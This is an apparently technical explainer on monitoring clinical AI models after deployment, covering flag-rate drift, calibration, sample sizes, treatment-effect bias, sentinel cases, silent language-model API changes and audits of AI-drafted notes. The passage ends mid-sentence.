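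The best-known example of a changing flag rate comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used risk score. For each health system, they compared a week of alerts from three weeks before its first COVID-19 case with a week from three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

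Part of that rise came from having fewer patients, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the healthier patients were gone. If the same 953 alerts had come from the 6,634 patients who remained, the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts, and Wong's team did not measure whether they were correct. Very sick COVID-19 patients may well have needed an alert of some kind, though perhaps not one that started treatment for bacterial sepsis. A hospital should therefore track the count as well as the share, because the count determines how much work falls on the nurses.

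A model's flag rate is easier to interpret alongside the human flag rate on the same cases, because a change in patients should affect both. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, made this comparison when they ran Google's mammography model silently at two London screening services. They had chosen the model's operating points using images from about 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. After roughly two weeks, the model had flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader had recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Cancer outcomes were not yet available, so the team used the recall rates to choose new operating points.

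The model's rates then fell to 6.7% and 10%. The team had aimed for a rate no more than two percentage points above the human reader's, and only the first service met that target. The model still ranked cases as well as it had on the older images, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both, so a new operating point was a reasonable remedy. Scanners were probably one cause. In the older data, the model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor from the same manufacturer. A hospital that tracks the flag rate for each scanner separately would see such a difference. It would still need time, because Kelly's team found that the mix of cases varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

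### The distribution of scores

The flag rate uses only one fact about each score, whether it exceeds the cut-off. The full distribution of scores contains more information. If $\pi$ is the share of scans with a bleed, the distribution of the score $s$ is

$$P(s) = \pi f_1(s) + (1-\pi) f_0(s)$$

where $f_1$ is the distribution among scans with a bleed and $f_0$ the distribution among scans without one. A software error that lowered every score slightly would shift the whole curve. The PSI or the KS test could pick this up even if few scans crossed the cut-off.

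Scans without a bleed make up 94% of the total, so $f_0$ dominates the curve and a test on all the scores may miss a problem with bleeds. Watching the band just below the cut-off separately helps. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and about 90 scans a month normally score between 0.4 and 0.5. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 75% because subtle bleeds slipped just under the cut-off, 27 more scans would land in that band, a rise of 30% and about three times the usual chance variation. The monthly total of flags would fall from 303 to 276, a change that would be easier to miss.

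This works only if the missed bleeds score just below the cut-off. A bleed that the model scores at 0.02 can't be distinguished by its score from thousands of normal scans. The equation also shows that a change in $\pi$ can look like a change in the model. If radiologists began to report tiny bleeds that they used to leave out, the scores would not change, but the model would be wrong more often.

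### Second opinions from other models

Zhongnan Fang and colleagues published a method in October 2025 that checks each output as it appears. Their ensemble monitoring model (EMM) consists of five smaller models with different designs, each trained to find brain bleeds. All five analyze the same scan as the hospital's main model, and the EMM reports what share of them agree with the main model. The radiologist can have more confidence in the output when agreement is high, and can look more closely or ask a colleague when it is low. The method needs no access to the main model's parameters or training data, which vendors rarely share.

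Stanford HAI's brief, which Fang co-wrote, reports a test on nearly 3,000 head scans. When the main model had predicted a bleed, the accuracy gained from warnings about low agreement far outweighed the false alarms, however common bleeds were. When it had predicted no bleed, the warnings gave modest gains if bleeds were common, but the false alarms often outweighed the benefit if bleeds were rare.

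The head-CT hospital's figures show why. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning appears for half of the main model's wrong outputs and for 10% of its correct ones:

| Per day | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10.1 | 89.9 |
| Wrong outputs | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Useful warnings | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| False warnings | 0.5 | 8.9 |

Among flagged scans, there are more than four useful warnings for every false one. Among unflagged scans, there are about 30 false warnings for every useful one, because almost all of the model's negative outputs are correct. If 30% of scans showed a bleed, there would be fewer than five false warnings for every useful one among unflagged scans.

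Whether 30 false warnings for each missed bleed caught is too many depends on how much reading time a false warning adds. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study in which false flags on head CTs lengthened the median reading time by 1 minute 14 seconds. If a false warning adds about the same, the hospital would spend about 37 minutes of extra reading time for each missed bleed that a warning caught. Some radiologists might accept that. But radiologists at this hospital read every scan anyway and would find most of those bleeds unaided, so the extra reading time for each bleed found only because of a warning is higher.

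The EMM tends to err on very subtle bleeds and on features that resemble bleeds, which radiologists also find difficult. Its performance differed by sex, age and race. A hospital needs labelled scans to train the five models, although the gains from more data levelled off after about a quarter of the training set.

The average agreement over a week or a month could also serve as a drift metric. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* proposes using it to detect the effects of new scanners or a changing mix of patients, but reports no results for this use. A new scanner might cause the same errors in all six models, so agreement would stay high while accuracy fell. Or it might cause errors only in the five small models, so agreement would fall even though the main model remained accurate.

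### What clinicians accept and override

A radiologist's reaction to the AI's output is a better-informed second opinion. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026) advises departments to track how often the AI and its users disagree. Four of the Mayo team's algorithms, for example, record this with buttons that let a radiologist accept a result, send it for correction or reject it.

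Button presses are hard to interpret. Radiologists at Mayo can use a result without pressing anything, so the counts may understate use. They often reject a result because the images are too noisy, which is not necessarily a problem with the algorithm. Cook's team traced one week's sharp rise in interactions with a body composition algorithm to a single new user who had been pressing the buttons for the wrong algorithm.

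Software can also check whether a model agrees with radiologists by reading their written reports. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) tested nine language models that read the conclusion of each head-CT report and recorded whether it mentioned a bleed, so that this could be compared with the output of a bleed-detection tool. This method takes no extra effort from radiologists, but those in the study could see the tool's result while they dictated, so their reports were not an independent check on it.

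The overall agreement rate is a poor summary when the condition is rare. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* examined 1,315 head CTs from a British company that reads scans remotely. The AI agreed with the auditing radiologists on 93.5% of them but missed 16 of the 112 bleeds. A program that never flagged anything would have agreed on 91.5%. Counting flags that the radiologist rejects separately from bleeds that the radiologist reports on unflagged scans is more useful. For the invented hospital, the baseline would be about 4.7 rejected flags and 0.6 unflagged bleeds a day.

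When radiologists and an AI disagree, either may be right. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which tested the tool on children with brittle bones, the majority of radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 cases and was right in 76 of them. A majority of several radiologists is harder to beat than one reader, but the same override rate could still mean a failing model in one department and tired readers in another.

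Overrides also depend on how much radiologists trust the model. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists and found that half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only 3% did when it conflicted with their first impression. Radiologists who distrust a tool whenever it disagrees with them will override a good model about as readily as a bad one, so a steady override rate is weak evidence that the model still works.

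If an AI system reports scans without a radiologist, this evidence is no longer available. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the films the AI classified as normal.

### The FAMOS study

The federated AI monitoring service (FAMOS) combines input, output and agreement metrics. Luis and colleagues tested it at two NHS trusts with two commercial products designed to detect abnormalities on chest X-rays. Each trust processed its images on its own network and shared only summary results. The study was a simulation using past X-rays, 898 at the first site and 564 at the second. Results reached the dashboard about 20 seconds after an image entered the system.

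FAMOS calculated a T² score for each input image. The 78 outliers at the first site are weak evidence of drift, because the cut-off would flag about that many in unchanged data. Their shared features are more informative. The paper attributes 90% of them to real image-quality problems, mostly poor patient positioning, followed by implants or other devices and image artefacts. However, its breakdown covers only 66 scans, or 85% of the 78. The paper also gives no comparable figure for the other 820 X-rays, some of which presumably showed pacemakers and badly positioned patients too.

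To monitor the outputs, the researchers first estimated how likely each product was to report each finding in a patient of a given age and sex. They then used CUSUM charts, which add up evidence of a change case by case, to check whether the odds of a finding had doubled or halved. Output results are available only for the first site because the second site's data were lost. The charts raised four alarms. One product reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often. The other reported masses in the mediastinum, the central part of the chest, more often than expected.

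These four alarms may be due to chance. The researchers set each chart's limit to give about a 5% risk of a false alarm and did not correct for the number of charts. For example, two products with 20 findings each would need 80 charts, and about four would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, so the charts had no known model change to detect. FAMOS ran successfully, but the study offers little evidence that it would detect a real failure. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

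In a separate part of the study on agreement with the AI, four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays apiece, in ten sessions of 18 over three months. They could accept an AI result only if they agreed with every finding in it. Agreement showed no trend at the first site. At the second it rose (p = 0.020), from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth according to the fitted model. No individual reader crossed the control limits, though one reader's agreement with the AI rose steadily and another's fell.

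With only 18 cases in a session, a reader whose true agreement rate is 70% will often score anywhere between 50% and 90%, so individual results are very noisy. The sites also differed in ways that could explain the contrast. The readers at the first site were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside for the task, while those at the second were senior trainees who fitted it around clinical duties and on-call work.

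### Earned trust or automation bias

Readers may agree with the AI more often because they have learned when it is reliable, or because they have stopped checking it. The second is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system at the expense of one's own judgement. Luis and her co-workers had no correct diagnoses for comparison, and they acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish the two explanations.

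Both can happen at once, as *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows. Radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They flagged 59% of the examinations without AI and 46% with it, closer to the AI's 36%. Their specificity rose from 67% to 85%, but their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%. Both changes moved them towards the AI, which had high specificity but a sensitivity of only 69%. A chart of their agreement with the AI would have shown a rise without revealing that sensitivity had fallen.

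To tell the explanations apart, a hospital has to look at cases where the model was wrong. A radiologist who has seen neither the AI's output nor the original report could reread a random sample of the accepted results. If readers used to reject 80% of the model's wrong outputs and now reject 60%, that suggests automation bias, regardless of how overall agreement has changed. If they still reject 80% and agree more often because the model makes fewer mistakes, their trust is justified.

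### Sentinel cases

Unlike these signals, sentinel cases make it easy to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the patients. The hospital keeps a fixed set of scans with known outputs and runs them through the model regularly, perhaps every night. A typical imaging model gives the same score every time for the same scan, so if a score moves by more than a tiny rounding difference, someone has changed the model, its settings or the software around it.

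Hospitals have long tested scanners with standard objects, and several groups recommend testing AI with standard cases in a similar way. *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a paper on quality assurance, proposes repeating the original acceptance tests with reference cases from both the vendor and the hospital. In *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, Barati, Duan and colleagues tested upgraded versions of software that outlines organs for radiotherapy, and they advise institutions to keep their own benchmark cases. If those cases are private, the vendor also cannot tune an update to them.

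Comparing scores is much better than comparing decisions. Suppose an update changes the flag decision on 2% of scans. A set of 50 randomly chosen sentinel cases would have only a 64% chance of including at least one of those scans, and the hospital would need about 150 cases to reach 95%. But the update will probably alter nearly every score at least slightly, so a dozen cases would be enough to detect it. The set should also include scans from every scanner in use and scans that score close to the operating point, since their decisions are the most likely to change.

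Staff can test the model and its image processing by sending the scans directly to the model's server. Sending them from the scanner's end of the network also tests the routing.

A changed score may be an improvement, so a sentinel alarm should lead to a question for the vendor and a test on labelled cases. It helps to know which version should be running, because a new score on a day with no recorded update suggests an unannounced change. According to the Royal College, British rules that took effect in October 2024 require providers to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed. Sentinel cases cannot reveal a new mix of patients, a badly adjusted scanner or a new definition of the disease, so they supplement the flag rate rather than replace it.

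### Language models that change without notice

Unannounced changes are a particular problem with language models, which many organisations use through a provider's servers. The provider can retrain the model, compress it to save money or alter the hidden instructions that precede every request. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that such updates can go unnoticed until users complain. It recommends fixing the model version where the provider allows it, and keeping test cases that reveal changes in the model's usual behaviour.

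*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes that providers had not disclosed, affecting 29 of the 189 online services it tracked and seven of the 10 providers. Two providers declined to give details, and one of those added that it makes changes regularly. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers requested a single token from each service every hour for more than four months and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities. This method cost about 14 cents a year per model, while two alternatives cost $146 and $332.

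Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so using an open model through someone else's server does not guarantee stability. A hospital that runs its own copy can control when the model changes. If a provider does not reveal probabilities, the hospital has to detect changes from the text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses this situation.

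The hospital can test a note-drafting model by checking whether its drafts record specific facts correctly over repeated runs. Comparing drafts word for word would raise constant false alarms, because the model may word the same consultation differently each time. Suppose the hospital has ten recorded consultations, with actors as patients, in which the patient mentions an allergy, and the model drafts a note for each one ten times. If the model normally includes the allergy in 98% of drafts, about two of the 100 will omit it. An unchanged model would omit it six or more times in fewer than 2% of batches of 100 drafts. If an update reduced the rate to 90%, about 94% of batches would have six or more omissions. The same drafts can be checked for doses, negations ("no chest pain") and which side of the body is affected. *Integrating natural language processing into radiation oncology* recommends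 repeating routine tests on a stable reference dataset, and also after downtime or a minor change such as new computing hardware.

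## Measuring accuracy once outcomes are known

Once the radiologist's report or the patient's outcome arrives, the hospital can count the model's errors directly. It has to decide which errors to count, and it needs enough cases for a reliable figure. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 publications on the subject. Traditional measures such as AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values appeared most often, but the publications gave few reasons for choosing them. Only nine described methods that had been tested or used in clinical practice.

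### Which measure answers which question

Sensitivity matters most for safety because it shows how many bleeds the model misses. PPV shows how much of the work of following up flags is wasted. Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, is as poor a summary for a rare condition as the overall agreement rate. The head-CT model is 94.7% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 94% accurate.

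PPV falls when the condition becomes rarer, so one publication in the review by Andersen and colleagues divides it by the share of cases with the condition, a ratio known as lift. This overcorrects, so if the share of scans with a bleed halves to 3%, the head-CT model's lift rises from 8.9 to 11.9. Reporting sensitivity and specificity beside PPV is simpler, because a change in frequency alone does not affect them. They can still change with the type of case. For example, patients with milder injuries may have smaller bleeds, which are harder to find.

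AUROC measures only ranking, so it can miss a dangerous failure. In the earlier case, subtle bleeds slip just below the cut-off of 0.5 and sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%, but AUROC drops by no more than about 0.005. Only about 90 of the 2,820 monthly scans without a bleed score between 0.4 and 0.5, so each bleed that slips into that range is newly outranked by at most 3% of them. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) also describes AUROC as easy to interpret but slow to reveal a change.

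### Calibration can fail while ranking holds

The value of a risk score matters as well as how it ranks patients. Suppose a sepsis model was well calibrated when the hospital introduced it, and sepsis then became half as common. The patients who develop sepsis have the same characteristics as before, and so do those who don't.

| Predicted risk | Patients before | Sepsis before | Patients now | Sepsis now | Observed risk now |
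|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,400 | 70 | 1,365 | 35 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 360 | 40 | 11.1% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 150 | 50 | 33.3% |

The AUROC is 0.77 in both periods. It compares patients who develop sepsis with patients who don't, so it doesn't depend on the size of each group. But the predicted risks are now much too high. If doctors give antibiotics at a predicted risk of 15% or more, they will treat the 360 patients in the middle row, whose real risk is 11%.

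The observed-to-expected ratio detects this. It divides the number of events by the sum of the predicted risks:

$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{35+40+50}{1365\times0.05 + 360\times0.20 + 150\times0.50} = \frac{125}{215} \approx 0.58$$

A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are right on average, and 0.58 means that only 58% of the predicted cases occurred.

Predictions can also be right on average and wrong for nearly everyone. Suppose a model gives 800 patients a risk of 5% and 200 patients a risk of 40%, so it expects 40 + 80 = 120 events. If the true risks are 8% and 28%, the hospital will see 64 + 56 = 120 events, and the ratio will be exactly 1. The calibration slope exposes this problem. An analyst fits the equation

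$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted risk and $b$ is the slope. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and here it is 0.59. In the sepsis table, by contrast, the slope is still 1, because the odds have halved at every level of risk. Staff therefore need both numbers, preferably beside a plot of predicted against observed risk.

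### How many cases a reliable figure needs

The head-CT hospital scans about 42 patients with a bleed each week. If the model finds 90% of them, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{42}} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percentage points either way. The formula is rough for so few cases, and a better one (Wilson's) gives a range of 77% to 96%. The margin depends on the number of cases that count towards each measure, so some measures settle much faster than others.

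| Measure | Calculated from | Margin after a week | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (90%) | Scans with a bleed | 9 points | 4 points | 1.3 points |
| PPV (53%) | Flagged scans | 12 points | 6 points | 1.6 points |
| Specificity (95%) | Scans without a bleed | 1.7 points | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |

Sensitivity, the most important measure for safety, therefore takes far longer to estimate reliably than specificity. In a month with 180 bleeds, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 75% would be clear. A fall to 85% would raise the expected number of missed bleeds from 18 to 27, but chance alone often produces between 10 and 26, so the hospital would overlook the fall in nearly half of such months.

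Comparisons with published figures need the same caution. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* combined 51 studies and found an average sensitivity of 94.5%. Three months of data could show whether the hospital's model falls short of that figure, but a week could not.

These calculations assume that somebody identifies every bleed. At this hospital the radiologists read all the scans, so their reports reveal most of the model's misses. If they stopped reading unflagged scans, the hospital would have to audit a sample to find misses. The model leaves about 90 scans a day unflagged and misses an average of 0.6 bleeds a day among them. Reading 10 of these scans a day would find about two missed bleeds a month, or about five if sensitivity fell to 75%. Even with no change in sensitivity, the audit would find five or more by chance in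 about one month in 20. Five would therefore be a reasonable warning level, but after a fall to 75% the audit would reach it in only about half of months.

The hospital can find more missed bleeds with the same ten daily rereads by using scores to choose the scans. It could reread all three daily scans that score between 0.4 and 0.5, plus seven chosen at random from the other 87. If half the missed bleeds score in that band, the ten rereads would find one every three days. To estimate the total number of misses, the analyst counts each miss from the random group about 12 times, because each of those seven scans represents about 12 of the 87. Without this weighting, the audit would badly underestimate the misses outside the band.

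The sample has to be larger still when a model works alone. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* cites studies in which models reached a sensitivity above 99% at cut-offs meant for unsupervised use, with a specificity of only 28% to 67%. For a hospital to confirm a sensitivity above 99% with 95% confidence, the model would have to catch about 300 abnormal X-rays in a row without a miss.

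### Late, wrong and missing answers

Some models predict events that take weeks or months to happen. If a model predicts death within 30 days, a report written on 1 March can cover only patients scored by 30 January. Including later patients whose outcome is already known would bias the report, because survival takes 30 days to confirm and the only outcomes known sooner are deaths.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest also measuring how well the model predicts an earlier event, such as death within five days. This substitute outcome need not meet the strict standards used in treatment studies, because a false alarm has much less serious consequences here. It is a sensible early warning, but a model could get worse at predicting later deaths while still predicting early ones well.

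Wrong labels can do more damage than late ones. *MLHOps* (2023) gives the example of sepsis labels taken from incorrect billing codes. For a rare condition, even a small rate of wrong labels can seriously distort measured sensitivity. Suppose the software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports wrongly records a bleed in 1% of the 94 daily scans without one. That adds about 0.9 false bleeds a day, and the model will have correctly left nearly all of them unflagged. Measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 78%, although the model has made no extra mistakes.

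*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* shows that the labelling method can change a model's measured accuracy. The researchers compared a bleed detector's results with language models' labels for 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the same scans, the detector scored 0.52 when GPT-4o supplied the labels and 0.57 when nine models voted on them. A hospital that upgrades its labelling software could therefore mistake the resulting change in score for drift. It should relabel some old reports with the new version before comparing periods.

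Two radiologists on the team also read 1,726 of the report conclusions and found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to label. Some contained only a statement that nothing had changed since the last scan. The share in ordinary reports is probably lower, because the team had mainly selected cases where the detector and the language models disagreed. The team left the ambiguous cases out of its analysis of the language models, but a detector may well be most likely to fail on those scans.

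Hospitals often check only such disagreements, because experts' time is scarce. Researchers in a head-CT study reported by Diagnostic Imaging likewise re-examined mainly the scans on which the AI and the radiology report differed. Checking only disagreements cannot reveal a bleed that both the model and the radiologist missed. Suppose the radiologists at the example hospital overlook a third of the 0.6 bleeds a day that the model misses, but find all the others. The records then show 5.8 bleeds a day, of which the model found 5.4, so its sensitivity appears to be 93%. The hospital could correct this figure by rereading a random sample of the scans on which the model and the radiologists agreed.

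Verification bias arises when a test's result affects who gets a definitive diagnosis. It is worse for conditions that need an invasive test to confirm. If only flagged patients have a biopsy, nearly every cancer on record will be one the model found.

### Small groups of patients

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose a tenth of the bleeds occur in patients under 40, and sensitivity in that group falls from 90% to 75%. Overall sensitivity drops by only 1.5 points, too little to detect with a month of data. Measuring the group separately shows the full 15-point drop, but the group has only 18 bleeds a month, so the margin of error is 14 points. A year of data would reduce it to 4 points.

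Feng and colleagues (2023) tested separate limits for each group in simulations. Such limits can detect a problem faster if it affects a group the hospital named in advance. They help less if the affected patients are spread across groups, and they need more baseline data and a correction for the number of tests. Age, sex and scanner are reasonable groupings to start with. For rarer groups, several hospitals would have to pool their results. The vendor is well placed to organise this, though Feng's 2022 paper notes the conflict of interest when a company monitors its own product.

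### How treatment hides accuracy

When a model predicts future events, its measured accuracy can be misleading even if the outcomes are recorded correctly. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 ward patients and flags 100 as likely to deteriorate. Without extra care, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, but staff respond promptly and prevent it in 20. Only 20 of the flagged patients are then recorded as deteriorating, so the model's measured precision is 20% instead of 40%.

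| | Without a response to the flags | With a response |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model's measured PPV has halved, even though the model is unchanged and 20 patients are better off. This problem mostly doesn't affect a head-CT model, because treating a bleed does not remove it from the original scan.

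Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how large the effect can become. They took a published model and real patient records, and altered the records as if staff had acted on the model's flags. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they changed the record to "treated" with a certain probability. If that patient had suffered the predicted event, they removed the event with a second probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. A value below 0.5 means that high-scoring patients had fewer events than low-scoring ones, here because the simulated treatment had protected them. The three researchers first presented these results with Singh in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025).

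The opposite error, in which a prediction looks correct because doctors acted on it, is more dangerous. For example, if a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors stop treatment as a result, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy and show that a model can have good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients.

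### Remedies for the treatment effect

The cleanest remedy is to hide the model's output for a random selection of patients and measure accuracy among them. Feng's 2022 paper describes this approach as statistically the best but ethically questionable. In the ward example, measuring a PPV of 40% to within 10 percentage points would take about 92 flagged patients whose flags were hidden from staff. About 18 of them would deteriorate who would not have done so if staff had seen the flags. That harm is hard to justify once staff rely on the model. A silent trial before launch avoids the problem because no one depends on the model yet.

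A hospital could instead track whether patients do better, which is its main goal. However, Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes may fail to improve because staff ignore the model or have no effective treatment to offer. Outcomes may also improve because of the season or a change in care unrelated to the model.

Another proposal is to make treatment an input to the model, so that it predicts risk with and without care. This works only if treated and untreated patients are comparable given the model's other inputs. They rarely are, because doctors treat the patients who look sickest. The model may then learn that treatment is a sign of high risk, which worsens the mismatch. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* favours designing models from the start to predict the outcome under a stated treatment, ideally with data from randomised trials. This approach could help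 future models but not those already in use.

Weighting uses ordinary patient records. Suppose staff treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients, and 8 of the 20 they leave untreated deteriorate. If every flagged patient had the same 20% chance of remaining untreated, each untreated patient can stand for five, which gives an estimated PPV of 8 × 5 / 100 = 40%. In practice the chance varies, so an analyst estimates it for each patient from the records. The method fails if doctors act on something the records do not contain, such as how ill a patient looks. It also becomes less reliable as staff come to trust the model and leave fewer flagged patients untreated. With 20 untreated patients, the estimate above has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. If staff treated 95 of the 100, the estimate would depend on only five patients.

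Feng and colleagues (2023) compared six ways of detecting a decline under these conditions. They simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment. A test that ignored the treatment effect was the fastest when the risk changed for all patients but one of the slowest in some other situations. Among the tests that allowed for treatment, the most powerful checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any of the chosen groups. It compared each prediction with the outcome under the care that the patient actually received. This test does not need weights, but it can react to a small flaw that was in the model from the start. Randomly assigning the follow-up appointments made detection faster in some situations and slower in others.

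Ansari and colleagues object that such tests show that accuracy has changed without showing by how much. They propose correcting the measured figures instead. Let $\text{CE}$ be the change in the overall event rate that the model causes, which in the ward example is a fall from 5% to 3%, or −0.02. Then

$$\text{PPV}_{\text{true}} = \text{PPV}_{\text{measured}} - \frac{\text{CE}}{P(\text{flag})} = 0.20 + \frac{0.02}{0.10} = 0.40$$

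$\text{CE}$ is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without the model. The researchers calculate it from the effect of the treatment and the change in how many patients receive it. If staff treat all 100 flagged patients, none of whom would otherwise have been treated, and the treatment lowers their risk by 20 points on average, then $\text{CE}$ is −0.20 × 0.10 = −0.02. Any error in the estimated effect also makes the corrected PPV wrong. If the treatment really lowers the risk by 15 points, the corrected PPV will be 5 points too high. The error nearly disappears when the treatment is in fixed supply, such as intensive care beds, because the model then changes which patients get a bed but not how many.

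In a simulation with a million patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, while the uncorrected sensitivity and PPV were wrong by about 40% and 65% of their true values. However, the simulated clinicians never based treatment on information unavailable to the model, so the simulation did not test the problem most likely to make the method fail in a real hospital. The method also assumes that the model influences care only through its flags and makes one prediction per patient, whereas many ward models update their scores throughout a stay.

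Ansari and colleagues conclude that treatment does not affect the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who remain free of the event, while Feng and colleagues state that treatment inflates it. They disagree because the first group asks what would have happened without the model, assuming that unflagged patients receive the same care either way, whereas the second asks what would have happened if every patient had received one particular treatment. The first question is usually more relevant to routine monitoring, so a rise in deterioration among unflagged patients is a useful warning. It stops being reliable if nurses watch those patients less closely because the model has not flagged them.

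No method is good enough to rely on alone. Every method requires knowing who received treatment and whether it came before or after the flag, so a hospital should record both from the first day. It should also be slow to retrain a model just because its measured accuracy has fallen. In the ward example, retraining on the new records would lead the model to rate patients like the 20 who were saved as low risk, and it might stop flagging them. Michigan Medicine's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a Mount Sinai study in which retraining could make a model worse for a similar reason.

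### Auditing generated notes

Reviewers assess a note-drafting model by counting errors in a sample of its drafts, because it has no sensitivity or PPV in the usual sense. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a system that listened to consultations and drafted 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts with a short form and rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it.

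| Finding | Share of the 356 drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18% |
| Contained invented information | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something said in the visit by mistake | 9.3% |
| Showed possible bias against a vulnerable group | 1.1% |
| Contained an error rated 4 or 5 for potential harm | 5.3% |

Of the 356 drafts sampled, 5.3% contained a serious error, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. One of these errors was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not planned. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error before the physicians edited them.

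It may not have been typical, because the physicians were volunteers and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested. They also judged notes of their own consultations, a median of 3.9 hours afterwards. A doctor who has forgotten a remark won't notice that it is missing from the draft. A second clinician who compares the draft with a recording would catch more, but would take much longer. The physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form, which probably doesn't include the time needed to read the draft properly.

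Error rates from different studies are hard to compare. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences, which found invented information in 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Those rates look much better than Davis's, but they are per sentence. If errors occur independently, about 26% of 20-sentence notes will contain at least one invention. Studies also define errors differently. According to *Beyond human ears*, some count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include omissions and inconsistencies. A hospital should therefore set its own definitions and unit of counting before the first audit and compare later results only with its own baseline.

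Monitoring of AI-written notes should also count omissions and false statements separately, because an update can reduce one and increase the other. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that a newer model wrote longer notes with fewer omissions, but longer notes also tended to contain more false statements. The overall error rate still fell with the newer model.

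Between audits, the hospital can track how much of each draft physicians change. In the 960 notes for which the Davis team had this figure, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the drafts unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so each physician needs a separate baseline. A fall in editing could mean better drafts or less careful reading, so Taylor and colleagues recommend watching the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes. Auditing a few unedited notes each month would help show which explanation is right.

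A second language model can check every draft against the transcript, listing each statement the transcript does not support and any important facts the draft leaves out. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and the checking model marks 80% of those and 10% of the others, clinicians would read 135 marked drafts and find 40 serious errors. To find as many by reading drafts at random, they would have to read about 800. They should still read a random sample of the unmarked drafts, because the other ten errors are among them.

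The share of drafts that the checker marks is not itself an error rate, but the hospital can estimate one if it knows how often the checker is wrong:

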